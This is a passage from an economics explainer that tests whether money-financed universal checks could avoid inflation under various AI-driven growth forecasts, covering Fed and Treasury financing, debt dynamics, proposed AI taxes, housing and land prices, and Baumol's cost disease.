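If the checks were too large for the growth available, the result would depend on whether the government raised them over time. Suppose it sends everyone $1,000 a month while output grows by 3% a year. Ignoring bank lending, prices rise by about 15% in the first year. If the check stays at $1,000, each year's new money is a smaller share of the growing money stock, and inflation falls to about 4% after ten years. By then prices have doubled, and the check buys what $480 buys today. If the government instead raises the check in line with nominal GDP, inflation stays at about 15% a year for as long as the program lasts.

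### Musk's forecast of tenfold growth

Musk's summit forecast of a tenfold economy in ten years means growth of about 26% a year, and at the same rate output would be a hundred times larger after twenty years. With k at 0.7, it leaves room for checks worth about 18% of GDP. (That is a share of the previous year's GDP. As a share of the larger GDP in the year when people receive the money, it is about 14%.)

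This program would be bigger than one that paid everyone $1,000 a month, and new money could pay for all of it without raising prices. Musk's claim about inflation is therefore consistent with his growth forecast, as long as the checks stay within that limit. The table shows what the limit would be in today's prices, leaving out bank lending.

| Year of 26% growth | Largest check per person |
|---|---|
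| First | $17,000 a year |
| Fifth | $43,000 a year |
| Tenth | $135,000 a year |

Even if growth of 26% began tomorrow, it would be the sixth year before new money could cover $50,000 each without raising prices. If growth built up gradually, it would take longer. Workers who lost their jobs in the first year would receive checks of about $1,400 a month, or larger checks that raised prices.

The amount of money the government can create without raising prices depends on how fast the economy is growing, not on how rich it is. After twenty years at Musk's growth rate, US output would be about $9 million per person, and the largest non-inflationary check would be $1.7 million a year. If growth then stopped because the country had run short of land, energy or things people wanted, the largest non-inflationary check would drop to zero. If the government kept creating money worth 18% of GDP, prices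 would rise by about 26% a year.

If growth slowed to 3% rather than stopping, an economy that size could still support about $200,000 a year per person from new money. But the checks would shrink by almost nine-tenths, and a government facing voters might well prefer inflation to a cut that large. It could also fund the checks with taxes instead, which an economy with so much output could easily afford.

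### What growth do forecasters expect?

Musk's own growth forecasts are hard to reconcile. On 24 December 2025 he wrote that double-digit US growth was coming within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to ForkLog. That would put double-digit growth between December 2026 and June 2027. By 18 September 2026 he was guessing that AI would roughly double growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%, "maybe even more". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) notes that even 4% is far above any mainstream forecast for the year.

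Earlier that month he had told G20 finance ministers that AI would probably enlarge the world economy by 20% to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026) treats this as a growth forecast, but his words fit a one-time gain better. He gave no date in the passage the agency quotes. A 25% gain is far smaller than a tenfold increase, and spread over ten years it would add a little over two percentage points to annual growth.

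Musk's 4% forecast matters most because it is recent and specific. It would leave room for about $220 a month in new money per recipient, but the ordinary growth of bank lending would use up all of that. If his forecast is right, new money could not pay for a universal high income in 2027 without raising prices.

Musk's forecast to Kamath that output growth would pass money growth within about three years has a similar problem. It was about an economy without the checks, where output had to outgrow only the 4% or 5% a year that lending and deficits were already adding to the money supply. With checks of $1,000 a month, output would have to grow by well over 20% a year.

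Forecasters outside Musk's companies disagree widely, though most expect growth much closer to the past than to his summit forecast. Tetlock (2026) and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median person in every group, including the AI company employees, who presumably knew the technology best, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically assume 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

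Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart with a much wider range of paths for US output per person up to 2050. One path rises steeply toward unlimited abundance, and another falls to zero because humanity is extinct. The path that Moneywise calls realistic adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which by the arithmetic above would pay for about $16 a month each.

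The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model in September 2026 that links growth to how much cognitive work AI takes over. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) use it to compare three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. The scenarios illustrate the effects of different rates of progress, and the abstract gives no probabilities for them. Even 15% growth would fall a little short of the 18% needed for checks of $1,000 a month.

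The table converts these growth rates into checks, at today's GDP and with the same 4% allowance for bank lending.

| Forecast or scenario | Output growth | Check per person | After bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in Tetlock's survey | 2.5% a year | $140 a month | nothing |
| Musk's guess for 2027 | 4% a year | $220 a month | nothing |
| Extreme scenario, Jones and colleagues | 15% a year | $820 a month | $600 a month |
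| Musk's tenfold growth in ten years | 26% a year | $1,430 a month | $1,210 a month |

Musk's rule follows from Hanke's formula, but Hanke rejects Musk's forecast. In 2026 he told Business Insider, according to TechSpot, that the idea of AI becoming almost free rested on "a disconnect from reality". He said AI is "incredibly costly" and needs huge amounts of water, power and physical capital. He thinks comparing AI with software is a mistake, because serving one more customer costs a software maker almost nothing, while every use of an AI system consumes computing power. He expects that companies will not replace everyone with AI, because the computing would cost more than employing people.

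This is a good argument against the idea that goods will be free, but a weaker one against rapid growth. Railroads and power stations were expensive too, and output still grew because they were worth more than they cost. Growth from AI depends on how fast its cost falls relative to what it can do. TechSpot contrasts Hanke's view with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has long argued that efficiency gains will bring the cost down.

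The expense of AI also matters because real output includes data centers, chips and robots as well as food and clothing. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, put the cost of developing and deploying AI across society at $5 trillion a year through 2040. If much of the new output consists of machines that companies buy, GDP can grow quickly while the supply of things households want grows slowly. People would spend their checks mostly on household goods, so consumer prices could rise even in a year when total output grew faster than the money supply.

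The most optimistic growth figures come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In its scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Even with the slowdown, Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments hold it to one doubling a year. A footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement puts the growth of world output during the 2030s at about 200-fold, or about 70% a year.

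The plan also includes a payment much like Musk's. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that a "Citizen's Dividend" would give every American adult $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would still have jobs. The investor Jim Chanos, who is known for betting against overpriced companies, replied sarcastically that this would happen around the time SpaceX's market value exceeded world output.

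Output growing at 85% would more than absorb the first payment. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would take about $12 trillion. If the government created all of it, today's money supply would grow by 54%. Later payments would be harder to absorb, because the dividend grows 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while an economy that doubles every year grows only eightfold. If new money just covered the dividend in 2032 and then grew in line with output, it would cover little more than a third of the dividend in 2035.

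Under the AI Futures Project's plan, however, companies would pay the government for permits to run computing power and robots, and most of those fees would fund the dividend. Because the payments would use existing dollars, they would not enlarge the money supply, and the limit of k × g would not apply to them.

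## How would the government pay for the checks, and does it matter how?

A federal check, like the AI Futures Project's dividend, does not have to create new money. Whether it increases M2 depends on where the Treasury gets the dollars. Its effect on prices depends on both that source and how the Federal Reserve responds.

### One $1,000 check, paid for in three ways

Galí (2020), in *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus*, starts from a budget equation that holds for any government with its own currency. In words, it is

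spending + old debt with interest = taxes + new borrowing + new money

If the government adds checks to the left side and cuts nothing else, at least one of the three items on the right has to rise.

The Treasury keeps its money in an account at the Fed. Commercial banks also have accounts there, and their balances are called reserves. Households keep their money in deposits at commercial banks. M2 counts household deposits but not the banks' reserves or the Treasury's balance.

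Suppose the government taxes a surgeon $1,000 and sends a cleaner a check for $1,000. When the surgeon pays, her bank takes $1,000 off her deposit and transfers $1,000 of reserves to the Treasury's account. When the cleaner deposits the check, his bank adds $1,000 to his deposit and collects $1,000 of reserves from the Treasury, so M2 ends up unchanged. Total spending probably rises a little, because the cleaner is likely to spend more of the money than the surgeon would have. If he spends $900 and she cuts back by $400, spending rises by $500.

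If the Treasury instead sells the surgeon a $1,000 bond, the account entries are the same and M2 again doesn't change. But the surgeon still has $1,000 of savings, now as a bond, so she has little reason to cut back, and spending rises by close to the full $900.

M2 does rise, however, when a bank buys the bond for itself. The bank pays with reserves, so no customer's deposit falls, and M2 is $1,000 higher once the cleaner deposits his check. Much the same happens when a retail money market fund buys the bond, because M2 includes people's holdings in those funds. Musk was therefore partly right when he told Kamath that deficits were adding to the money supply.

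In the third case, the Fed adds $1,000 to the Treasury's account. The cleaner's deposit and his bank's reserves each rise by $1,000, and nobody gives anything up.

| Source of the $1,000 | M2 | Bank reserves | Debt held by the public | Spending at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the surgeon | no change | no change | no change | +$500 |
| Bond sold to the surgeon | no change | no change | +$1,000 | about +$900 |
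| Bond sold to a bank | +$1,000 | no change | +$1,000 | about +$900 |
| New money from the Fed | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | no change | about +$900 |

The methods in the last three rows have the same effect on spending at first, even though M2 rises in only two of them. Borrowing and new money differ mainly afterwards, in who has to pay interest, whether people expect higher taxes, and whether the Fed tries to cancel the effect.

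### What the law allows

Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can spend money only if Congress has passed a law allowing it, so neither Trump nor his Treasury secretary could start a universal payment alone. Barrington calls the need for legislation "a rather large legal step" between Musk's idea and an actual check.

The Federal Reserve Act adds a second restriction by letting the Fed buy Treasury debt only in the open market, from banks, dealers and other investors, and not from the Treasury itself. Congress allowed limited direct purchases from 1942 until 1981, when it let the permission lapse. So the Treasury could not create money "in the database", as Musk put it to The Economist, because the database belongs to the Fed.

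The Treasury and the Fed could easily get around the ban. The Treasury could sell a bond to a dealer on Monday and the Fed could buy it from the dealer on Tuesday, with the same result as in the last row of the table. But the Fed would have to agree, and by law it decides for itself what to buy.

*Last chance*, an August 2026 post on the economics blog The Market Monetarist, reports that the Fed's holdings of Treasury bills rose by $338 billion in eight months, to $534 billion. The increase equals about $125 a month for each US resident. The Fed describes the purchases as routine management of bank reserves. The post argues that the difference between this and paying for the deficit is intent, which can't be determined from a balance sheet.

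A more practical test is whether the new money is permanent, though nobody can apply it until years after the checks have gone out. If the Fed later sells the bills, or lets them mature without replacing them, the Treasury has to borrow from the public after all, and the checks will have been financed by borrowing instead of new money.

### How the Fed could cancel the effect on prices

If Congress borrowed to send out checks and people spent the money, the Fed would expect inflation to exceed its 2% target and would raise interest rates. Some families would then put off buying a house, and some companies would cancel plans to expand. The Fed would keep raising rates until the spending it had discouraged roughly matched the spending the checks had added.

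Checks of $1,000 a month would cost 12.8% of GDP. If people spent 60% of that money, the Fed would have to discourage other spending worth nearly 8% of GDP, about twice what Americans spend on building and improving homes. It could probably do this, but only with very high interest rates. The checks would then not cause inflation, as Musk claims, but only because the Fed had reduced other spending, including spending by the companies that build data centers and robots.

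The Fed is already raising interest rates. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* that its target range is 3.75% to 4%, and that traders saw a 99.6% chance of another quarter-point increase on 9 December. Because the Fed is raising rates to slow spending, it could not ignore several trillion dollars of new checks.

### Helicopter money

If the Fed creates the money for the checks and promises never to withdraw it, it cannot also cancel the checks' effect. Economists call this helicopter money, after a thought experiment in a 1969 essay by Milton Friedman. A helicopter drops $1,000 in bills over a community, which in his example doubles the cash everyone holds. People have more cash than they want, so they try to spend the excess. But each purchase only passes the bills to someone else, so the community as a whole cannot get rid of them. Prices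 rise until they have doubled, at which point people want to hold all the cash they have. On the bread island, before the robots, a drop of $1,000 would raise the price of a loaf from $2 to $4.

Friedman first assumed that everyone believed the helicopter drop of money would never happen again. He then considered repeated drops, which are closer to a monthly check. Prices then rise by more than the quantity of money does, as in hyperinflations but on a smaller scale.

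Galí notes that Friedman did not mean the helicopter as a recommendation. But in 1948 Friedman had recommended a related policy, in which the government would print money to cover its deficits in recessions and use its surpluses to withdraw money in booms. It is hard to say what that rule would imply for the economy Musk describes, which would have booming output and mass unemployment at the same time.

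In *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money*, Buiter (2014) argues that new money raises spending more reliably than borrowing does. When the government borrows to send out a check, people may expect higher taxes later and save some of the money to pay them. But the government never has to redeem a dollar, which its holder can use to pay taxes but which carries no other claim on the government. New money therefore makes people wealthier without leaving them a debt to repay through taxes.

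Buiter shows that a permanent drop of this kind always raises household demand if three conditions hold. People must value money for something besides the interest it pays, such as convenience. The government must never have to redeem it. Money must also be worth something, so that people accept it in payment. He concludes that a government can raise demand "in principle without limit", and that inflation below target is therefore a policy choice. He deliberately leaves open whether the extra demand would raise output or prices. On the island before the robots, the extra demand would raise only prices, because the bakers are already making all the bread they can.

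Galí models the effects on output and prices, using a standard model in which companies change their prices only now and then. He compares a tax cut funded by new money with the same cut funded by borrowing. Everyone in his model pays the same tax, so a tax cut works exactly like a universal check. If the government borrows, the central bank holds inflation at zero by adjusting interest rates, and the check has no effect on output because households save it, foreseeing the taxes that will repay the debt. If the government uses new money, the central bank gives up control of the interest rate and creates whatever money the government needs. Households then spend much more, and both output and prices rise. If companies could change their prices at once, only prices would rise.

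The model exaggerates the difference between borrowing and creating new money. Its households plan far ahead and can all afford to save, whereas someone who has just lost a job to AI would spend the check however the government financed it. Galí says he wanted qualitative lessons, not realistic numbers. He also assumes an economy with no long-run growth, so his results do not cover Musk's main point, that output would be growing very fast. They do show that the choice between borrowing and new money matters mainly because it changes what the central bank does.

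### Is new money free?

Musk talks as if creating money costs the government nothing. In *Helicopter Money* (2016), Borio, Disyatat and Zabai dispute this based on how central banks set interest rates. Two of the three worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

After the check in the last row of the table, the cleaner's bank has $1,000 more in reserves than it needs. It tries to lend them overnight to other banks, but after a universal payment those banks have too many as well. If reserves earn nothing, the overnight interest rate falls to zero. The central bank then has three options:

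- It can leave the rate at zero for good, and give up raising rates to fight inflation.
- It can pay interest on the reserves, as the Fed does now. The government as a whole, counting the Fed and the Treasury together, then pays about as much as if it had borrowed.
- It can force banks to hold the extra reserves without interest. That is a tax on banks, which may pass it on to their customers.

Issuing paper money would not avoid the problem. Borio and Disyatat (2016) point out in *Helicopter money* that people would deposit any cash they did not want, and their banks would exchange it for reserves. Government checks end up as reserves in the same way. According to VoxEU's *The true costs of helicopter money*, Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly argued that once money pays interest, it is a costly liability like any other government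 debt.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Demystifying monetary finance* accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. It favors the third option, and argues that the tax on banks would arise only after interest rates and inflation had risen, by which time the new money would have revived a weak economy. This is a good answer for a country stuck in a slump with interest rates at zero, the situation both sides had in mind in 2016.

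In the United States in late 2026, by contrast, the interest rate is a little under 4%. At that rate, paying everyone $1,000 a month with new reserves would add about $160 billion to the government's yearly interest costs after one year, and about $1.6 trillion a year after ten. If interest rates fell to zero, as Musk expects, the new money would add no interest costs, but people would need the checks before then.

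Cash is the only money on which the government never pays interest, and people hold roughly $2.4 trillion of it. If their demand for cash grew at 26% a year, in line with Musk's tenfold forecast, the government could issue about $620 billion of new cash in the first year without raising prices, or $150 a month per person. The limit of $1,430 a month at the same growth rate assumes that people would keep most of the new money as bank deposits. The Fed would have to pay interest on the reserves behind those deposits.

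### Could the checks bankrupt the government?

Sanyal said that a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Musk thinks the United States is already on course for bankruptcy. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the country was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*).

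A bankrupt company cannot pay what it owes. The US government owes dollars, and the Fed can create dollars, so the government could default only by choice, for instance if Congress refused to raise the debt limit. Sanyal's word is therefore wrong for the United States if taken literally. It fits better for countries that borrow in a foreign currency, or for those like Greece that share a currency and cannot create it alone. The checks would still lead to higher taxes, higher interest payments or higher prices.

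The government has little slack to begin with. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, gives the Treasury's figures for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026:

| Fiscal year 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.4 trillion |
| Spending | $7.4 trillion |
| Deficit | $1.99 trillion |
| Net interest | $1.05 trillion (a record 3.2% of GDP) |
| Gross debt | $40 trillion |
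| Debt held by the public | about 100% of GDP |

Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*, puts the deficit at 6.2% of GDP, compared with a 50-year average of 3.8%. She puts interest at $1.14 trillion, using a measure from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). According to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), this measure covers only the interest on Treasury debt, while a smaller measure also includes other interest that the government pays and receives. That difference in definition explains most of the gap between the two.

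Checks of $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. To cover that, the government would have to raise its revenue by about three-quarters or triple the deficit to about 19% of GDP.

How quickly the debt would then grow depends on the interest rate and on economic growth. Each year, interest makes the debt larger and growth makes it smaller relative to GDP. The government also adds its primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest and is now about 3% of GDP. If i is the average interest rate and n is the growth of nominal GDP, then

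next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + i)/(1 + n) + primary deficit

The table applies this formula for ten years, starting from 100% of GDP, with the check growing at the same rate as GDP. The interest rates are assumptions.

| Scenario | Nominal growth | Interest rate | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 6% | 4% | 110% of GDP |
| $1,000 a month, borrowed | 6% | 4% | 228% of GDP |
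| $1,000 a month, borrowed, with Musk's growth | 28% | 10% | 110% of GDP |

Growth on the scale Musk forecasts would make the checks affordable even if the government borrowed to pay for them. Without that growth, the debt would more than double relative to the economy. The second row is optimistic because investors would probably demand more than 4% to lend that much.

They already demand more than that on long loans. *Last chance* reports that the yield (the interest rate investors earn) on 30-year Treasury bonds closed at 5.31% in August, the highest since 2007. It was still climbing in late September, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Yields Keep Climbing. The 30-Year Note Reached a Multi-Decade High* (2026). The 10-year yield was 4.94% on 27 November. About a third of the publicly held debt, more than $10 trillion, matures within a year, so the Treasury will have to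 refinance it at current rates. Each extra percentage point of interest on that part alone would cost about $100 billion a year.

Bond prices also suggest that investors do not expect Musk's boom. Tiarsmith quotes the strategist Matthew Hornbach, who calculates that a 10-year yield near 5% implies growth of about 5.5% a year for a decade, including inflation. With 2% inflation, real growth would be about 3.5% a year, which is healthy but far below 26%.

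The falling prices Musk predicts could make the debt harder to repay, since the government would owe the same number of dollars and each would be worth more. But tax revenue depends on total income in dollars, not on prices alone. On the bread island with robots and $200 of new money, total income rises from $1,000 to $1,200, so a government debt of $1,000 would shrink relative to income even though prices had fallen by 40%.

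### When borrowing ends in money creation

In 1981 the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace described how a government could start by borrowing and be forced to create money later. Their paper, *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, assumes that the public will hold only so much government debt relative to the size of the economy. If the legislature keeps running deficits after the debt reaches that limit, the government can't borrow more, and the central bank has to cover them with new money. Raising interest rates early can make the eventual inflation worse, because the government owes more by the time it reaches the limit.

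Buiter, in *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace*, argues that the deficit ends up determining how fast money grows, even where velocity is constant and inflation seems to depend only on money. The inflation would not follow if the central bank refused to create the money and the legislature had to cut spending or raise taxes. Andolfatto (2021), in *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?*, says the central message is that central banks may be unable to control long-run inflation without support from the government's budget.

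If that is right, the Fed could hold prices down for years while Congress borrowed to pay for the checks, and Musk's claim could look correct for most of a decade before the inflation came.

Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, found that the effect was small in a model fitted to the US economy. This is somewhat reassuring, but in 1996 debt held by the public was less than half of GDP and the deficit was under 2% of GDP. Universal checks would move both much further from the conditions he studied.

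Sargent and Wallace also assumed that the interest rate exceeds the economy's growth rate, which has often not been true. *Last chance* reports that the 30-year yield was above nominal growth in 89% of quarters from 1980 to 1999, but in only 19% since 2020. Nominal growth was still above the yield in fiscal 2026, at about 6%, but about two-thirds of it was inflation. If the Fed brought inflation down to 2% and real growth stayed at 2%, nominal growth would be about 4%, well below the current yield on long bonds. Rapid growth from AI could remove the problem if interest rates did not rise as fast.

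### Taxing the people and companies that profit from AI

Widerquist replied to Musk on 20 April 2026. He called Musk's inflation prediction possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking", and said that nobody could rely on it to fund a basic income year after year. He argued that people who gain from the payments will spend more, so at some point the government will most likely have to get wealthier people to spend less. He thinks a well-targeted tax is the best way to do that, and he faults Musk for not saying that people at the top should be willing to pay more.

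Widerquist also thinks the sums are manageable. He and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar estimate that a basic income just high enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. This is far below 12.8% mainly because it is a net cost. If the surgeon receives $12,000 a year in checks and pays $12,000 more in tax, she costs the program nothing. The estimate is also for a poverty-level income, which is smaller than the high income Musk promises.

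His argument is sound, but it makes the choice of tax harder. To hold down prices, a tax has to make people buy less. A billionaire who pays another $1,000 will probably not change what he buys. If the cleaner then spends $900 of his check, total spending rises by nearly $900, even though the government has borrowed nothing and M2 is the same. A tax that falls only on the very rich could therefore pay for the whole program and still leave most of the pressure on prices. Taxing the surgeon, or people who earn less than she does, would reduce spending more but would be harder to get through Congress.

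In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, floated a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue each time someone used a model. Companies would probably pass much of the tax on to customers. This would raise the price of AI services slightly once, with no further effect on inflation. The tax would raise little compared with the cost of the checks. For a 3% tax to fund $1,000 a month for everyone, AI companies would need sales of about $137 trillion a year, more than four times US GDP.

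In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. The tax would make automation more expensive. That might protect some jobs and so reduce the need for checks, but it would also delay the extra output, as would the taxes Marinescu discussed. The permit fees in the AI Futures Project's plan would have a similar effect by design.

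A tax on the profits of AI companies would add less to their prices, because a company already charging the most profitable price has little reason to raise it when the government takes a share of the profit. But investors might build fewer data centers and robot factories, which would mean fewer goods later. In 2021, Sam Altman proposed a variant in which large companies would give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a public fund, which would pay every adult. Companies would not need cash to pay the tax. But if the fund sold shares to pay people, the buyers would mostly use savings rather than money they had planned to spend, so total spending would rise much as it does when the government sells bonds.

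A tax on consumption is the most direct way to restrain spending. *Last chance* proposes a 10% value-added tax, a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, though to repair Social Security's finances and not to pay for checks. American consumer spending is a little over two-thirds of GDP, so even with no exemptions the tax would raise at most about 7% of GDP, or roughly half the cost of checks of $1,000 a month. It would also raise consumer prices as soon as it took effect. The post says the Fed should allow for that one-time rise, so that people don't mistake a tax change for a change in monetary policy.

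## What would happen to the prices of housing, land and other things AI cannot multiply?

Rents could rise steeply even if fast growth or higher taxes kept the average price level steady. Pratyush Rai, the start-up founder who criticized Musk's post, worried that if everyone gets a high income, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle", according to Fox Business. eWeek reports that Musk answered a similar objection by saying everyone could have a penthouse. Musk was thinking of the building. Robots might make that cheap, but they cannot copy its location, which was Rai's main concern.

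### The building and the land under it

A house that sells for $500,000 might include $300,000 for the building and $200,000 for the land. If robots cut construction costs by 90% and the land price stays the same, the building costs $30,000 and the house can sell for $230,000, or 54% less.

Buyers would get that saving at the edge of a city surrounded by farmland, because builders there compete with each other and can always find another plot. A crowded city center has no spare plots, so families bid against each other for the existing homes. If they will still pay $500,000 to live there, a builder with $30,000 in construction costs can offer up to $470,000 for the land, and the landowner gets the whole saving.

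Universal checks would also push up bids. Suppose 100 families want the ten houses on a lake shore. The price settles at about what the eleventh-highest bidder would pay, since the ten buyers have to outbid that family. If the checks let every family bid $50,000 more, the price rises by $50,000 and the same ten families get the houses. Rai is right about goods like these, because paying everyone cannot give everyone more of them.

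Robots might eventually build a large, well-made apartment for every household, but the top floor of a tower has room for only a few, and part of its appeal is that most people live lower down. Economists call things that people value because others lack them positional goods. In *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete*, published in The Daily Economy, the economist Peter C. Earle argues that an abundance of good AI-made substitutes could raise the price of an original. He also lists the time of skilled surgeons and sought-after performers as permanently scarce. He may be wrong about surgeons, because patients mainly want a successful operation and might accept a robot, whereas a singer's fans want to hear that particular person.

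Technology can also make some locations less scarce. A house 60 miles from the office is more attractive if the commuter can sleep in a self-driving car. AI tutors could make good teaching plentiful, but they could not create more places at a school that parents choose because it rejects most applicants.

### How a steady average can hide large changes

A relative price is the price of one thing compared with the prices of others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows that American relative prices have changed greatly over the past four decades. The consumer price index, or CPI, averages the prices households pay, weighting each item by its share of their spending. The table gives the levels for October 2026, with the 1982–84 average set at 100.

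| Item | Price level | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 138 | −59% |
| New vehicles | 180 | −47% |
| All items | 338 | none |
| Shelter | 433 | +28% |
| Medical care services | 657 | +95% |

Competition for scarce things does not by itself cause general inflation. Suppose the bread island, with its robots and $1,200 of money, also has ten beachfront plots that rent for $40 a year each. The islanders spend $400 on the plots, which leaves $800 for 1,000 loaves, or 80 cents a loaf. If they bid the rents up to $60, they have $600 left for bread, and the price of a loaf falls to 60 cents. The plots cost 50% more and bread costs 25% less, but the islanders still pay $1,200 for the same goods, so the average price has not changed.

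Rai's objection therefore shows that a high income might not buy what people expect. The checks would cause inflation only if total spending also outgrew output.

Average prices could still behave very differently from what Musk predicts. Shelter makes up 35.2% of the CPI. The next table is a rough test in which shelter stands for everything scarce and its price rises 10% a year, while the other 64.8% stands for everything AI can produce and its price falls 20% a year. The table shows the spending of a household that starts at $100 and keeps buying the same things.

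| After | Scarce goods | AI-made goods | Total | Scarce share of spending | Inflation that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $35.20 | $64.80 | $100.00 | 35% | |
| 1 year | $38.72 | $51.84 | $90.56 | 43% | −9.4% |
| 3 years | $46.85 | $33.18 | $80.03 | 59% | −4.8% |
| 5 years | $56.69 | $21.23 | $77.92 | 73% | −0.2% |
| 7 years | $68.59 | $13.59 | $82.18 | 83% | +3.6% |
| 10 years | $91.30 | $6.96 | $98.26 | 93% | +7.2% |

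Scarce goods rise in price at a constant rate and everything else falls at a constant rate, but the average goes from 9% deflation to 7% inflation because the household spends a growing share of its money on scarce goods. Average prices stop falling once scarce goods take two-thirds of spending. Over the whole decade the average price level hardly changes, so Musk could say there had been no inflation, even though rents had risen 2.6-fold and everything else had become 89% cheaper.

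The change in a person's living costs would depend heavily on whether they rent or own their home. A tenant who starts out spending $1,000 a month on rent and $1,000 on other things would need $2,701 a month after ten years to live the same way. Her neighbor, who owns his home outright and starts out spending $1,000 a month on other things, would need $107.

The result depends heavily on three of the example's assumptions. The first is what counts as scarce. Much of the cost of shelter is for the building. If land is only a third of that cost, prices fall for nine years instead of five. Counting medical services, tuition and childcare as scarce raises the scarce share of spending to about 45%, based on the weights in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Prices then fall for only three years.

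The second assumption is that the household never changes what it buys. If it moved to a smaller home and bought more of the cheap goods, keeping shelter at 35% of its spending, the average would keep falling by about 10% a year and reach about $33 after ten years.

The third is that people can afford rents that rise by 10% a year. After 11 years, the rent alone would exceed the household's original $100. Rents could keep rising only if dollar incomes rose too, and large money-financed checks are one way to raise them.

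The CPI would also miss part of any land boom because it excludes house prices. It counts only rents, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Young families might see house prices double while official inflation was zero.

### Baumol's cost disease

Land is scarce because nobody can make more of it, but some services become expensive for another reason. The American economist William Baumol noticed this pattern in the performing arts. Musicians needed as much time to play a piece in the 20th century as in the 19th, yet their pay rose because factory wages were rising and orchestras had to compete for talent, according to EBSCO's *Baumol's cost disease*. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) extended the idea to whole economies.

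Suppose an hour's work produces either one chair or one haircut, so each costs the same. If better machines let a worker make ten chairs an hour while a haircut still takes an hour, a haircut will come to cost as much as ten chairs, because barbers who earned less than chair makers would switch to making chairs.

Musk's forecast of mass unemployment would weaken this mechanism. If factories and offices hired hardly anyone, barbers and nurses would have few better-paid jobs to leave for, and people who had lost other work might compete to replace them. Generous checks would have the opposite effect by making people choosier about jobs. Land would stay scarce either way, so it is probably the more lasting problem.

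The cost disease is visible in American data. Yale economist William Nordhaus examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found in *Baumol's Diseases* (2006) that relative prices rose in industries with slow technical progress, and that these industries' growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth.

The size of this drag depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much more of something people buy, relative to other things, when its relative price falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in relative price raises the relative quantity people buy by about 5%, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. With an elasticity above one, the quantity rises by enough that the share grows.

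Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested this on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which implies an elasticity below one. But the shares changed so little that this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year. Information technology's share of spending, by contrast, rose while its prices fell.

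A drag of 0.1% is trivial, but it comes from a period when relative prices moved slowly. In the two-part example they move by more than a quarter every year. If the output of AI-made goods grew by 40% a year and the output of scarce goods did not grow, total consumption would grow by 26% a year at today's spending shares, which happens to match Musk's tenfold forecast. Once scarce goods took two-thirds of spending, the same growth in AI-made goods would raise total consumption by only 13% a year. That would roughly halve the amount of new money the government could hand out each year without raising prices.

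### Bottlenecks in production

Slow sectors can also limit what the fast ones produce. If robots can build a house in a day but the permit takes a year, faster robots will not get anyone a house sooner. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until hardly any are left. Workers still end up with about two-thirds of all income, because the few things only they can do become more valuable.

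Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the three, has since tried to measure how tight these limits are. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

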